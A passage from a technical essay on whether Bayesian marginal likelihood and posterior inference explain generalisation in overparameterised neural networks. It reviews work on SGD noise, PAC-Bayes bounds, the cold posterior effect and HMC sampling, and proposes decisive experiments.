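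Smith and Le also suggested how SGD might find solutions with a high marginal likelihood. The gradient pulls the weights towards low error, while the noise from small batches pushes them out of sharp minima, where the Occam factor is small. An intermediate amount of noise should therefore be best. With step size $\eta$, $n$ training examples and batches of size $B$, the noise level is roughly $\eta n/B$, so the best batch size should be proportional to $\eta n$.

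Smith and Le tested this on MNIST with an MLP of 800 ReLU units and no regularisation. When trained on 1,000 images, the MLP generalised better with batches of 30 than with the full set. The best batch size grew in proportion to the step size over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the size of the training set above about 20,000 images. These results are good evidence that the noise level matters in this MLP. But any theory in which some noise level is best predicts the same proportions, and Smith and Le did not compute the MLP's marginal likelihood.

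### Choosing decay constants and architectures

Thodberg compared networks that estimate the fat content of minced pork from near-infrared light. The networks had ten inputs, one to eight hidden units and three separate decay constants. Those with higher marginal likelihood tended to have lower test error. Thodberg then averaged the predictions of the 12 networks with three hidden units whose log marginal likelihood exceeded −270. The averaged prediction had an error 21 per cent lower than a non-Bayesian analysis with early stopping, and 6 per cent lower than the mean error of the 12 networks. The 12 networks therefore had a mean error about 16 per cent lower than the early-stopping analysis, so most of the gain did not come from averaging.

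The marginal likelihood also correctly predicted the effect of pruning, which means removing connections. When Thodberg pruned the networks with six hidden units, their marginal likelihood fell slightly and their test error rose slightly. But these networks were tiny (one with three hidden units has fewer than 50 weights).

In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021), Immer, Bauer and colleagues extended MacKay's method to much larger networks. They treat each layer separately and approximate its matrix of second derivatives by a product of two smaller matrices. For a layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs, this replaces about 6.1 billion entries with 625,000. Every few epochs, they adjust each layer's decay constant to raise the estimated marginal likelihood. This roughly doubles the training time but needs no held-out data.

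They compared the resulting test accuracy with that of networks whose penalties were mostly chosen by cross-validation. The last column uses a cruder approximation that ignores all interactions between weights.

| Data and network | Cross-validation | Marginal likelihood | Marginal likelihood, cruder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 98.22% | 98.38% | 97.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 88.09% | 89.83% | 85.72% |
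| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.41% | 80.46% | 80.17% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 83.73% | 86.11% | 85.82% |

The method did at least as well as cross-validation in every row, though part of its advantage may come from having a separate constant for each layer. For the MLPs, the cruder approximation did worse than cross-validation, so the quality of the estimate matters. One version of the method also failed outright on a small data set about yachts, where its test log loss was 5.89, compared with 1.01 for the best cross-validated method.

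Immer and colleagues also ranked about 40 architectures on each of three data sets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between marginal likelihood and test accuracy was 97 per cent (100 per cent would mean identical rankings). On Fashion-MNIST, where the candidates included MLPs, it was 69 per cent. They think it was lower because the marginal likelihood was often higher for much smaller networks than for slightly more accurate ones.

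### A sum of predictions

The marginal likelihood looks like a statement about the prior, but one can also read it as a record of predictions. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\log P(D) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{<i}),$$

where $D_{<i}$ stands for the examples before the $i$-th. Each term is the log probability that the model gives to the next label after updating its posterior on all the earlier ones.

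The single unit from the section on simple functions, with inputs of 0 or 1, gives an example. If the correct output is 1 on $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the unit assigns probability 1/2 to the first output before seeing any labels, 3/4 to the second given the first, and 2/3 to the third given the first two. The product is 1/4, which is the prior probability of that list of outputs. A model that treats each label as a coin flip assigns the list a probability of only 1/8, because it doesn't learn from earlier labels.

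This explains why Smith and Le's total never fell below 555 with random labels. Earlier examples give no information about the next random label, so on average no model can have a log loss below log 2 per label.

Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, describe the sum as the area under a learning curve. A model that needs few examples to predict well has a small total loss and so a high marginal likelihood. For linear models, they estimate the terms with sample-then-optimise, in which they train from random starting weights on the first $i - 1$ examples, then record the loss on example $i$. Summing these losses, averaging the sums over runs and reversing the sign gives a lower bound on $\log P(D)$. The gap is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between each posterior and the next. Averaging several runs' predicted probabilities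 before taking the logarithm tightens the bound.

The procedure also works for infinitely wide networks with He and colleagues' correction. On MNIST, it gave a higher value to a convolutional network than to an MLP, consistent with the fact that convolutional networks usually perform better on images.

SGD does something similar, because it measures the loss on each batch before using that batch to update the weights. If updates on one batch help with the next, the loss falls quickly. Lyle and colleagues therefore conjectured that the sum of training losses would predict generalisation in ordinary networks too, and on Fashion-MNIST it correlated strongly with test loss. They call this evidence preliminary. After the first epoch, the network has seen every batch, so later losses no longer measure how well it predicts new data.

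### From prior probability to a guarantee

A high prior probability can also guarantee a low test error. Suppose that a function $f$ has prior probability $P(f)$ and test error above ε. It fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Now choose a separate threshold for each function,

$$\varepsilon_f = \frac{\log\frac{1}{P(f)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{n},$$

so that $e^{-\varepsilon_f n} = \delta P(f)$. These probabilities add up to at most δ over all functions. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every function that fits the training data therefore has a test error of at most $\varepsilon_f$.

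The seven-input problem has 128 labels, so a uniform prior gives every function $\log(1/P(f)) = 88.7$. With 64 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the error is 1.43, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The MLP's most common random function had a probability of about 1.1 per cent. If that function fits the 64 examples, the limit falls to 12 per cent. Mingard and colleagues explain that the bound is tighter for a learner whose bias matches the data, and that it reduces to the standard textbook bound under a uniform prior.

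PAC-Bayes theorems extend this idea to distributions over weights, which matters because a single setting of continuous weights has prior probability zero. One fixes a prior $P$ before seeing the data and then chooses any distribution $Q$ over the weights. If networks drawn from $Q$ have average training error $\hat e$ and average test error $e$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat e \,\|\, e) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \log\frac{n}{\delta}}{n - 1}.$$

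The left side measures the difference between two biased coins with those error rates, and it equals $-\log(1 - e)$ when the training error is zero. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to networks that fit the data, its density on those networks is $1/P(D)$ times the prior's, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \log(1/P(D))$. A higher marginal likelihood therefore gives a stronger guarantee, as in the theorem Valle Pérez and colleagues used.

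In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed such guarantees for MLPs with up to millions of weights on a two-class version of MNIST. They trained a network by SGD, centred a Gaussian on its weights with a separate width for each weight, and then adjusted the centre and widths to minimise the bound. The resulting upper limit on test error was between 16 and 22 per cent, depending on the architecture, compared with about 3 per cent when the limit was calculated from held-out images.

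With 50,000 examples and zero training error, guaranteeing a test error of at most 17 per cent requires a divergence of about 9,300. Predicting the labels by coin flips would give $\log(1/P(D)) = 34{,}700$ and a guaranteed test error of at most 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. Wilson and Izmailov note that Dziugaite and Roy's bound guarantees nothing on random labels.

They also dealt rigorously with choosing the prior after seeing the data, which Wolpert had criticised in MacKay's work. They listed the possible prior widths in advance and gave each a share of δ. Choosing the $j$-th width adds about $2\log j + 0.5$ to the numerator. This is 9.7 for the hundredth width, which is negligible next to a divergence in the thousands.

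The guarantees show that wide basins of low error must generalise to some extent, but they are too loose to explain an error of 3 per cent. They also apply to networks with randomly perturbed weights, not to the single network that SGD found. A bound can hold without ranking models correctly, and Lyle and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which PAC-Bayes bounds correlated only modestly with test error.

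Wilson (2025) is much more optimistic, arguing in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that decades-old frameworks can explain good generalisation in overparameterised models, because bounds of this kind depend on which solutions the prior favours and not on how many are possible. One suitable prior assigns a probability of roughly $2^{-C}$ to a network that compresses to $C$ bits. If a network fits 50,000 examples and compresses to 5,000 bits, the simple bound above limits its error to 7 per cent. For the smaller MLP of Zhang and colleagues, stored uncompressed with 32 bits per weight, the same formula gives an error rate limit of 537, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

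On this view, one should use a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. Wilson's example is a polynomial of order 150 with a heavier penalty on higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise. Textbooks often show the marginal likelihood peaking at a polynomial of moderate order, as it did in one of MacKay's demonstrations. Wilson attributes this to a prior that treats all coefficients alike. With a prior that expects smaller coefficients on higher powers, the marginal likelihood could favour an arbitrarily high order.

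Wilson is right that a large network must generalise if it fits the data and compresses well, whatever optimiser produced it. But the bound assumes both conditions and doesn't explain why gradient descent without a penalty finds a compressible network when less compressible ones fit equally well.

### When the better predictor has the lower marginal likelihood

MacKay knew that the guarantee behind model comparison fails when no candidate is true. In *Hyperparameters, Evidence and Generalisation for an Unrealisable Rule* (1994), Marion and Saad calculated the effect for a linear model whose targets come from a mixture of two linear rules. If both rules apply to inputs with the same spread, the mismatch acts like extra noise, and maximising the marginal likelihood still gives the best penalty. If the spreads differ, the average target becomes a nonlinear function of the input, and maximising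 the marginal likelihood no longer gives the best penalty. Even for fairly large departures from linearity, though, the error was only a few per cent above its minimum.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) raises a more fundamental objection. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas generalisation depends on how well the posterior predicts new data. When the log marginal likelihood is written as a sum of one-step log predictive probabilities, the earliest terms count as much as the last, although the model has seen very little data at that point.

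Lotfi and colleagues give the example of estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. Suppose the prior on the mean is centred on zero and the first measurement is 1. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 1,000 lowers the log probability of that measurement from −3.2 to −7.8. The predictions for the second measurement are then almost identical, with means of 0.99 and 1.00 and variances of 1.99 and 2.00. The model with the wider prior is about 100 times less plausible, but it predicts equally well from then on. Lotfi and colleagues also constructed a model with a narrow prior in the wrong place, which fitted the data poorly but still had a higher marginal likelihood than a model with a vague prior. The model with the vague prior learned faster, so fast learning does not guarantee a high marginal likelihood when the models' first predictions differ.

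Their second example uses sums of sine and cosine waves. They generated 100 noisy points from waves of nine frequencies, with smaller coefficients at higher frequencies, and fitted models with three and nine frequencies. Both models had the same prior variance for every coefficient. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model, a ratio of about 65 billion in favour of the worse model. The nine-frequency model predicted better once it was fitted to about 50 points, but the three-frequency model had the higher marginal likelihood up to 296 points.

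The conflict disappeared when they gave the nine-frequency model a prior that favoured smaller coefficients at higher frequencies. MacKay would have expected this, since he treated such disagreements as signs of a poor prior. But searching for models with higher marginal likelihood can also lead to overfitting. Lotfi and colleagues let an MLP set the mean of a Gaussian process prior and trained it to maximise the marginal likelihood. It overfitted the training points, much as Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis would.

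Their experiments with 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-100 are the most relevant here, because training without a penalty corresponds to the limit of small α. With α = 100, marginal likelihood and test accuracy were positively correlated. As α fell to 0.1 and then 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, although accuracy hardly changed. The marginal likelihood was therefore most misleading at the smallest α.

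Inferring α from the data, as Immer and colleagues do, restored a positive correlation overall. With a single α for the whole network, however, the correlation was still negative among the plain convolutional networks and became positive only when Lotfi and colleagues included the residual ones. A high correlation across a mixed set of architectures may therefore be of little help in choosing a network within one family.

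As a partial remedy, they drop the first $m - 1$ terms of the sum:

$$\log P(D_{\ge m} \mid D_{<m}) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{<i}).$$

This conditional marginal likelihood correctly favoured the nine-frequency model and correlated positively with accuracy for both large and small α. The main exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident. Correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

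The conditional marginal likelihood is a better tool for choosing models, but it gives weaker support to MacKay's explanation. It is calculated by conditioning the model on part of the training data and scoring its predictions on the rest, so it is close to cross-validation. Its success shows that performance on some unseen examples predicts performance on others, and this can be true even if the prior didn't favour the right functions.

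*Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Islam, Deighan and colleagues, 2026) uses the marginal likelihood to shortlist networks, but accepts one only if its forecasts on held-out data are good enough. Some networks with a high marginal likelihood failed this test.

### Errors from the Gaussian approximation

Some of the failures with large networks may come from the estimate of the marginal likelihood and not from the marginal likelihood itself. The crudest estimate, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty of $\frac12\log n$ for every parameter. This penalty is reasonable if the data constrain each direction in parameter space more tightly as $n$ grows, but they never constrain a flat direction.

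Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, measured the resulting error in linear models with $d$ parameters of which the data can determine only $r$ combinations. The exact penalty grows as $\frac{r}{2}\log n$, so the criterion overcharges by

$$\frac{d - r}{2}\log n.$$

With six parameters, one determined combination and 400 examples, the excess is about 15, which makes the model look three million times less plausible than it is. In Rao's experiments, the error shrank as $r$ approached $d$, and penalising $r$ parameters instead of $d$ removed it. Adding parameters that leave the set of possible functions unchanged also lowers the criterion's score.

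MacKay's own formula avoids this error because a flat direction contributes $\frac12\log(\alpha/\alpha) = 0$. The formula is exact for these linear models, but it fails for neural networks because their flat directions are flat only near the point where one measures the curvature.

The network $f(x) = w_1w_2x$ shows how. Suppose its weights have a standard Gaussian prior and the data are 10,000 examples with $x = 1$, noise of variance 1 and targets of exactly zero. The posterior peaks at $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, where the error has no curvature in any direction, so MacKay's formula gives no penalty. But moving both weights away from zero together raises the error steeply. The exact penalty, which can be calculated for a network this small, is 3.15, while the information criterion gives 9.21.

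The Gaussian approximation can also underestimate the marginal likelihood by missing other solutions. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with data that depend on a single weight through $\sin w$, so that equally good solutions recur every $2\pi$. Making a uniform prior ten times as wide includes about ten times as many solutions, and the true marginal likelihood hardly changes. The Gaussian covers only one solution, so its estimate falls by a factor of ten.

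An MLP has both curved valleys and many separate solutions, so one can't tell in advance whether the estimate is too high or too low. The negative correlations at small α could therefore be partly due to error in the approximation. The examples with Gaussian means and waves don't have this problem, because their marginal likelihoods are exact.

### What a decisive test would need

Nested sampling can estimate the marginal likelihood of a small network without the Gaussian approximation. Javid, Handley and colleagues (2020) used it in *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks*. The method keeps a set of weight settings drawn from the prior and repeatedly replaces the one that fits worst with a better-fitting one. Each replacement shrinks the remaining prior volume by a known average factor. Adding up the likelihood times the volume removed at each step gives the marginal likelihood, even when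 the posterior has many peaks.

They applied it to 49 combinations of architecture, nonlinear function and prior on Boston house prices, averaging over ten random splits. Marginal likelihood correlated well with test error, and models with a high marginal likelihood tended to have a low error. But the models formed three clusters, according to their nonlinear function and type of prior, so differences between the clusters may account for part of the correlation. The largest network had 156 parameters and every training set had 253 houses, so none of the networks was overparameterised.

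A decisive test would use the same method on MLPs with several times more weights than training examples. The prior would be the standard distribution of starting weights, fixed in advance, since that is the only prior that could apply to training without a penalty. The test would vary only the width and compare the marginal likelihood at each width with the test error of networks trained by SGD without weight decay.

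Peleg and Hein's sampling experiments already provide a rough test for training sets of up to 32 images, using the share of random networks that fit the training set as the marginal likelihood. As depth increased, this share fell and accuracy after SGD fell or stayed about the same, in line with MacKay's account. But the share hardly changed with width, so it did not predict the benefit of wider networks under SGD.

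## Does full Bayesian inference predict better than ordinary training?

If an MLP trained without a penalty generalises because training approximates Bayesian inference, then a more exact posterior should predict at least as well.

There is a theorem behind this expectation. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the posterior average gives to each possible label of a new example, and let $q(y)$ be the prediction of any other method. If the prior and the likelihood describe the data correctly, the expected log loss of the other method is

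$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The last term is never negative, so no method can beat the posterior average if the prior is right. But nobody believes that a standard prior over network weights is exactly right, so we need experiments to find out whether full Bayesian inference predicts better in practice.

### Averaging networks and finding a good one

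A Bayesian prediction averages over many networks, and averaging helps almost any collection of networks, whether or not they come from a posterior. For $K$ networks with predictions $f_1, \dots, f_K$ and mean prediction $\bar f$,

$$(y - \bar f)^2 = \frac1K\sum_k (y - f_k)^2 - \frac1K\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2.$$

Suppose the target is 5 and two networks predict 4 and 8. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The average prediction is 6, with a squared error of 1. The disagreement between the networks accounts for the whole improvement of 4.

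A posterior average can beat a single trained network even if its members are individually no better. This gain comes from averaging, so it doesn't help explain why a single unregularised MLP generalises, which depends on how training finds one good network. The fair comparison for a posterior average is a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights.

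Wilson and Izmailov regard deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian averages. In a small regression problem, they computed a nearly exact posterior average and found that an ensemble of 50 networks came closer to it than a standard variational method. They also trained 18-layer convolutional networks of different widths on images. With SGD alone, test error fell, rose and fell again as width increased, especially when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. When they averaged predictions over several Gaussians, each centred on a different trained network, the error fell steadily with width. Averaging removed the rise, so variation between networks probably caused much of it.

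### The early record

In 1993, MacKay won a contest to predict the energy use of a building. The American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers supplied four months of hourly weather and energy data and asked for predictions for the next 54 days. The networks in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* had many inputs, some of which were probably irrelevant, so MacKay gave each input its own decay constant and used the evidence framework to infer all 28 constants per network. This method, called automatic relevance determination, should give an irrelevant input a large constant, which pushes its weights towards zero.

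The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the mean. For the second column, MacKay trained the winning networks further with only three decay constants. The last row is a separate task, which was to replace an expensive light sensor with four cheap ones.

| Target | MacKay's entry | With three decay constants | Runner-up | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 16.9 |
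| Cooling water | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| Heating water | 15.2 | 14.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| Sunlight | 3.20 | not tested | 2.75 | 6.19 |

Most of the winning margin came from the heating-water predictions, where the simpler penalty did even better. The entry was also only partly Bayesian, because MacKay had trouble computing the marginal likelihood and instead ranked the networks by their error on held-out data and averaged the best ones. These averages beat every individual network on the held-out data. The contest shows that carefully penalised, averaged MLPs could beat the other entries, but MacKay did not test an unregularised network.

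Sarle compared Bayesian training with early stopping in 1995. Even the crudest Bayesian method, which maximises over the weights and decay constants together, generalised better than early stopping on nonlinear functions. The method produces a single network, so the gain did not come from averaging. But the method needed at least twice as many training cases as weights, so the result does not cover overparameterised networks.

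Neal replaced MacKay's Gaussian approximation with samples from the posterior. The simplest sampler proposes small random changes to the weights and is hopelessly slow for networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a moving particle. It gives the particle a random momentum, follows the gradient for many small steps, and accepts the end point with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\text{end})}{P(\text{start})}\right),$$

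where $P$ is the joint probability of the weights and the momentum. The particle can travel far in one move and still have a good chance of acceptance. Averaging over the accepted weights gives the exact Bayesian prediction in the limit of a long run.

Neal reports that HMC works very well on problems of moderate size. In one of his later examples, a network with 17,457 parameters predicts a biological response from 1,776 features of a molecule. It had 3,000 training cases, or almost six parameters per case, and the run took ten hours on one graphics card. Neal plotted the error of single draws separately from the error of averages over up to 1,000 iterations, which is the right way to separate the two gains, but the experiment did not include a network trained by SGD.

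### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) posed the most serious challenge to the Bayesian account in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*. They sampled the posteriors of popular deep networks and found that the posterior average predicted systematically worse than simpler methods, including a single network trained by SGD, even though averaging normally improves predictions.

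Predictions improved significantly when they sharpened the posterior with a temperature $T$ below 1:

$$P_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[P(D \mid w)\,P(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. At $T = 0.1$ it is the posterior from counting every training example ten times and multiplying the decay constant by ten. Some papers apply the temperature only to the likelihood, which leaves the prior unchanged. The improvement at low temperatures is called the cold posterior effect. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the best temperatures were far below 1.

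In MacKay's quadratic approximation, cooling shrinks the variance along direction $i$ to $T/(\lambda_i + \alpha)$, as weaker noise did in Langevin dynamics. On average, a draw therefore has a higher training error than the most probable weights by

$$\frac12\sum_i \lambda_i\,\frac{T}{\lambda_i + \alpha} = \frac{T\gamma}{2},$$

where γ is the effective number of parameters. With 50,000 examples and γ = 10,000, this costs 0.1 per example at $T = 1$ but only 0.001 at $T = 0.01$. The effect thus means that the Bayesian average improves as its draws close in on the weights that ordinary training with weight decay looks for.

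### A more exact posterior

An inaccurate sampler could also make a good posterior look bad. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tried to rule this out by running several HMC chains on the full training set instead of random batches. According to Neal, they used 512 of Google's TPU processors. The method takes far too much computation for everyday use, but it gives the best available evidence of what these posteriors predict.

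Izmailov and colleagues found that the posterior average performed very well at $T = 1$, including on CIFAR-10, and could beat both standard training and deep ensembles. They attributed most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. Changing the variance of the prior made little difference. Two methods that need less computation, one based on Langevin dynamics and the other variational, sometimes predicted fairly well but did not closely reproduce the HMC predictions, so poor predictions from such approximations are weak evidence against the posterior itself.

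HMC predictions were poor, however, when the test inputs came from a modified distribution. One likely reason is that the posterior stays as wide as the prior for weights that the training data don't constrain. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every training image. Its weights never affect the training error, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If a test image has noise in that corner, each network drawn from the posterior adds its own random contribution, and because the units are nonlinear, these contributions don't cancel completely when the predictions are averaged. Weight decay would shrink the same weights to zero. Unregularised gradient descent leaves them at their starting values, so it should have the same weakness, but only mildly if those values are small.

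Neal finds both this failure and the small effect of the prior variance puzzling, and would like to repeat the experiments with decay constants inferred from the data.

### Why cooling helps

Data augmentation makes it unclear what the likelihood should be. An image and its cropped and flipped copies carry more information than one image but less than the same number of independent images. The usual calculation counts them as one image, and a temperature below 1 gives them more influence. This can't be the whole explanation, because Nabarro and colleagues still found the cold posterior effect after treating augmentation in a principled Bayesian way (reviewed in Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*).

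The likelihood may also be wrong because people have curated the data. Image collections tend to leave out pictures whose content is ambiguous. If a picture enters the data set only when $S$ people independently give it the same label, the probability that they all choose label $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x, w)^S.$$

This is the usual likelihood at a temperature of $1/S$. With ten labellers, the correct posterior would look like a cold posterior with $T = 0.1$. Laurence Aitchison proposed curation as an explanation for the cold posterior effect, but *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that it accounts for only part of the effect.

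A poor prior is another possible explanation. With a wide Gaussian prior, a randomly drawn network may assign nearly all images to the same class, which is unrealistic. Wilson and Izmailov reproduced this but did not think it mattered much, because the prior only had the wrong scale and the posterior corrected it quickly as training data arrived. They think the similarities that an architecture implies between images matter more, because more data do not remove their influence.

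They also suggest that cooling may compensate for having too few samples. Suppose the posterior is a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions and we estimate its mean, which is zero, from $J$ independent draws. The estimate is typically off by $\sqrt{d/J}$. With ten million weights and ten draws, the error is 1,000. Drawing at temperature $T = 0.01$ reduces it to 100, so samples from a cold posterior can estimate the ordinary posterior's mean more accurately than the same number of samples from the ordinary posterior.

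More than one of these explanations can be true. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, produced the effect with each of their three factors alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the causes all lead to underfitting, because the effect can occur only if the posterior underfits. This agrees with the quadratic calculation, where cooling lowers the training error of a typical draw.

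Wilson and Izmailov add that every model is wrong to some extent, so it would be surprising if $T = 1$ were ever the best setting. This is a reasonable defence of cooling as a practical method, but it gives less support to the Bayesian explanation of generalisation, because choosing the temperature on held-out data adds information that the prior and the training set did not provide.

### Changing the prior or the method

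If a poor prior causes the effect, replacing that prior should change how much cooling helps. Cheng and colleagues tested four families of prior with seven approximate inference methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The priors ranged from the Gaussian to the Cauchy, which allows occasional very large weights. They lowered the temperature from 1 to $10^{-7}$, ran each setting with three random seeds, and used no data augmentation.

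The choice of prior had little effect on accuracy or the benefit of cooling, but the inference method affected both. Variational methods that treat every weight as an independent Gaussian showed a pronounced cold posterior effect and made the worst predictions, even at their best temperatures. Results for a version of MacKay's Gaussian approximation varied. Methods that train a set of networks together and push them to differ were much less sensitive to temperature and often matched or beat SGD. The experiments used no data augmentation, so augmentation cannot have caused the cold posterior effect in the Gaussian methods.

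The experiment does not fully rule out the prior as a cause of the effect. Cheng and colleagues fixed the scale of each prior in advance and did not try priors designed for a particular architecture. Fortuin and colleagues had earlier used a sampling method and found that priors with heavier tails could improve predictions and weaken the effect. A crude approximation may hide such differences between priors. Cheng and colleagues also used convolutional networks, and their SGD baseline used weight decay.

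Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, provide more direct evidence about MLPs. They asked what happens to a posterior when a network has more units than it needs. Take the linear network

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} u_m v_m\, x,$$

with independent Gaussian priors on all the weights, and suppose the data fix the sum $\sum_m u_m v_m$ at 1. By symmetry, each product $u_m v_m$ has mean $1/M$. With 1,000 hidden units, the covariance between a unit's two weights is 0.001, and each weight taken alone has almost the same distribution as under the prior. Yet the function is completely determined. The information from the data lies in how the weights combine, so a posterior can look almost like its prior, weight by weight, and still have learned the task.

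Extra units may also make sampling easier. If every ReLU unit is off for all inputs, the gradient vanishes and a sampler can get stuck. In a simple network with one positive input, the chance that all $M$ units are off is $2^{-M}$, which is 1 in 4 for two units and less than 1 in a million for 20. In larger experiments, predictions stopped improving much after about 10 to 20 chains, which suggests that a sampler doesn't need to visit thousands of separate solutions.

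Kobialka and colleagues then compared posterior sampling against ensembles of ten networks on four regression tasks. The MLPs had three hidden layers of 16 units and about 700 parameters. The table gives root-mean-square errors on test data.

| Task | Training examples (approximate) | Ensemble of ten | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 1,050 | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Bicycle hire | 12,200 | 0.253 | 0.262 |
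| Concrete strength | 720 | 0.297 | 0.270 |
| Building energy | 540 | 0.050 | 0.041 |

Sampling was clearly better on airfoil noise and building energy. The other two differences were smaller than the variation between data splits.

Larger ensembles still predicted less accurately than the chains. On airfoil noise, with a larger MLP and equal computing time, ten chains had an error of 0.142 and an ensemble of 125 networks had one of 0.287. On a radar data set, a single chain classified 94.4 per cent of test cases correctly, compared with 91.5 per cent for an ensemble of 8,000 networks. That difference is only about two of the roughly 70 test cases, but the chain also gave better probabilities.

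The airfoil result is evidence against the claim that training approximately samples from the posterior. If each training run were a posterior draw, the average over 125 runs would be close to the exact posterior average, and HMC or any other sampler could hardly improve on it. But sampling halved the error, so these trained networks did not follow the posterior. However, Kobialka and colleagues trained them with weight decay and early stopping, so the result does not directly test unregularised training.

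The advantage was much smaller on images. For a small residual network on CIFAR-10, ten chains reached an accuracy of 82.7 per cent, an ensemble of ten trained networks reached 82.2, and a Gaussian approximation around one trained network reached 78.5. If the single trained network was about as accurate as the approximation around it, averaging added nearly four percentage points, and replacing trained networks with posterior samples added another half a point.

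### Infinitely wide networks

The posterior of an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process and needs no sampling. Aitchison (2019) noted in *Why bigger is not always better* that infinite networks perform considerably worse than the best finite networks trained by SGD. Infinite networks have a fixed kernel, so they cannot learn new features.

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) found that infinitely wide fully connected networks generally predicted better than finite trained ones, while finite convolutional networks predicted better than infinite ones. In MLPs, then, exact inference with a fixed kernel can be at least as good as training, which fits the Bayesian account. However, part of that advantage may come from averaging, because a Gaussian process prediction is an average over infinitely many networks.

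Infinitely wide networks can still learn features. The Gaussian limit arises because each hidden unit's contribution shrinks to zero as units are added. Neal showed that if the output weights have a Cauchy prior whose width shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of hidden units, a few units keep a large effect however wide the network becomes. These units can represent features found in the data. Computing this posterior directly is infeasible, so one would again have to sample finite networks.

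### A comparison that could decide the matter

Experiments so far have mostly compared a Bayesian average with a single trained network, or with an ensemble that had explicit regularisation. A better test would train one overparameterised MLP many times with plain SGD, without weight decay, early stopping or data augmentation. It would compare these networks with many samples from the posterior of the same MLP at $T = 1$, drawn using HMC chains long enough to give consistent results. The prior would be the distribution of the starting weights, fixed before anyone looked at the test data. The likelihood would assume almost no label noise, because the trained networks fit every label.

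One would then compare single trained networks with single posterior draws, and the average of the trained networks with the average of the draws. If training samples from the posterior, trained networks and draws should predict equally well in both comparisons. If training instead ends near the centre of the posterior, the averages should predict equally well, but single trained networks should predict better than single draws, as they did in Mingard's experiment with a chaotic MLP. If the trained networks predict better in both comparisons, gradient descent contributes something that is not in the prior or the likelihood.

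Such a test is feasible for small networks. Neal trained a network with several parameters per training case in ten hours on one graphics card. A training set of a few thousand MNIST images would be much larger than those used in the random sampling experiments.
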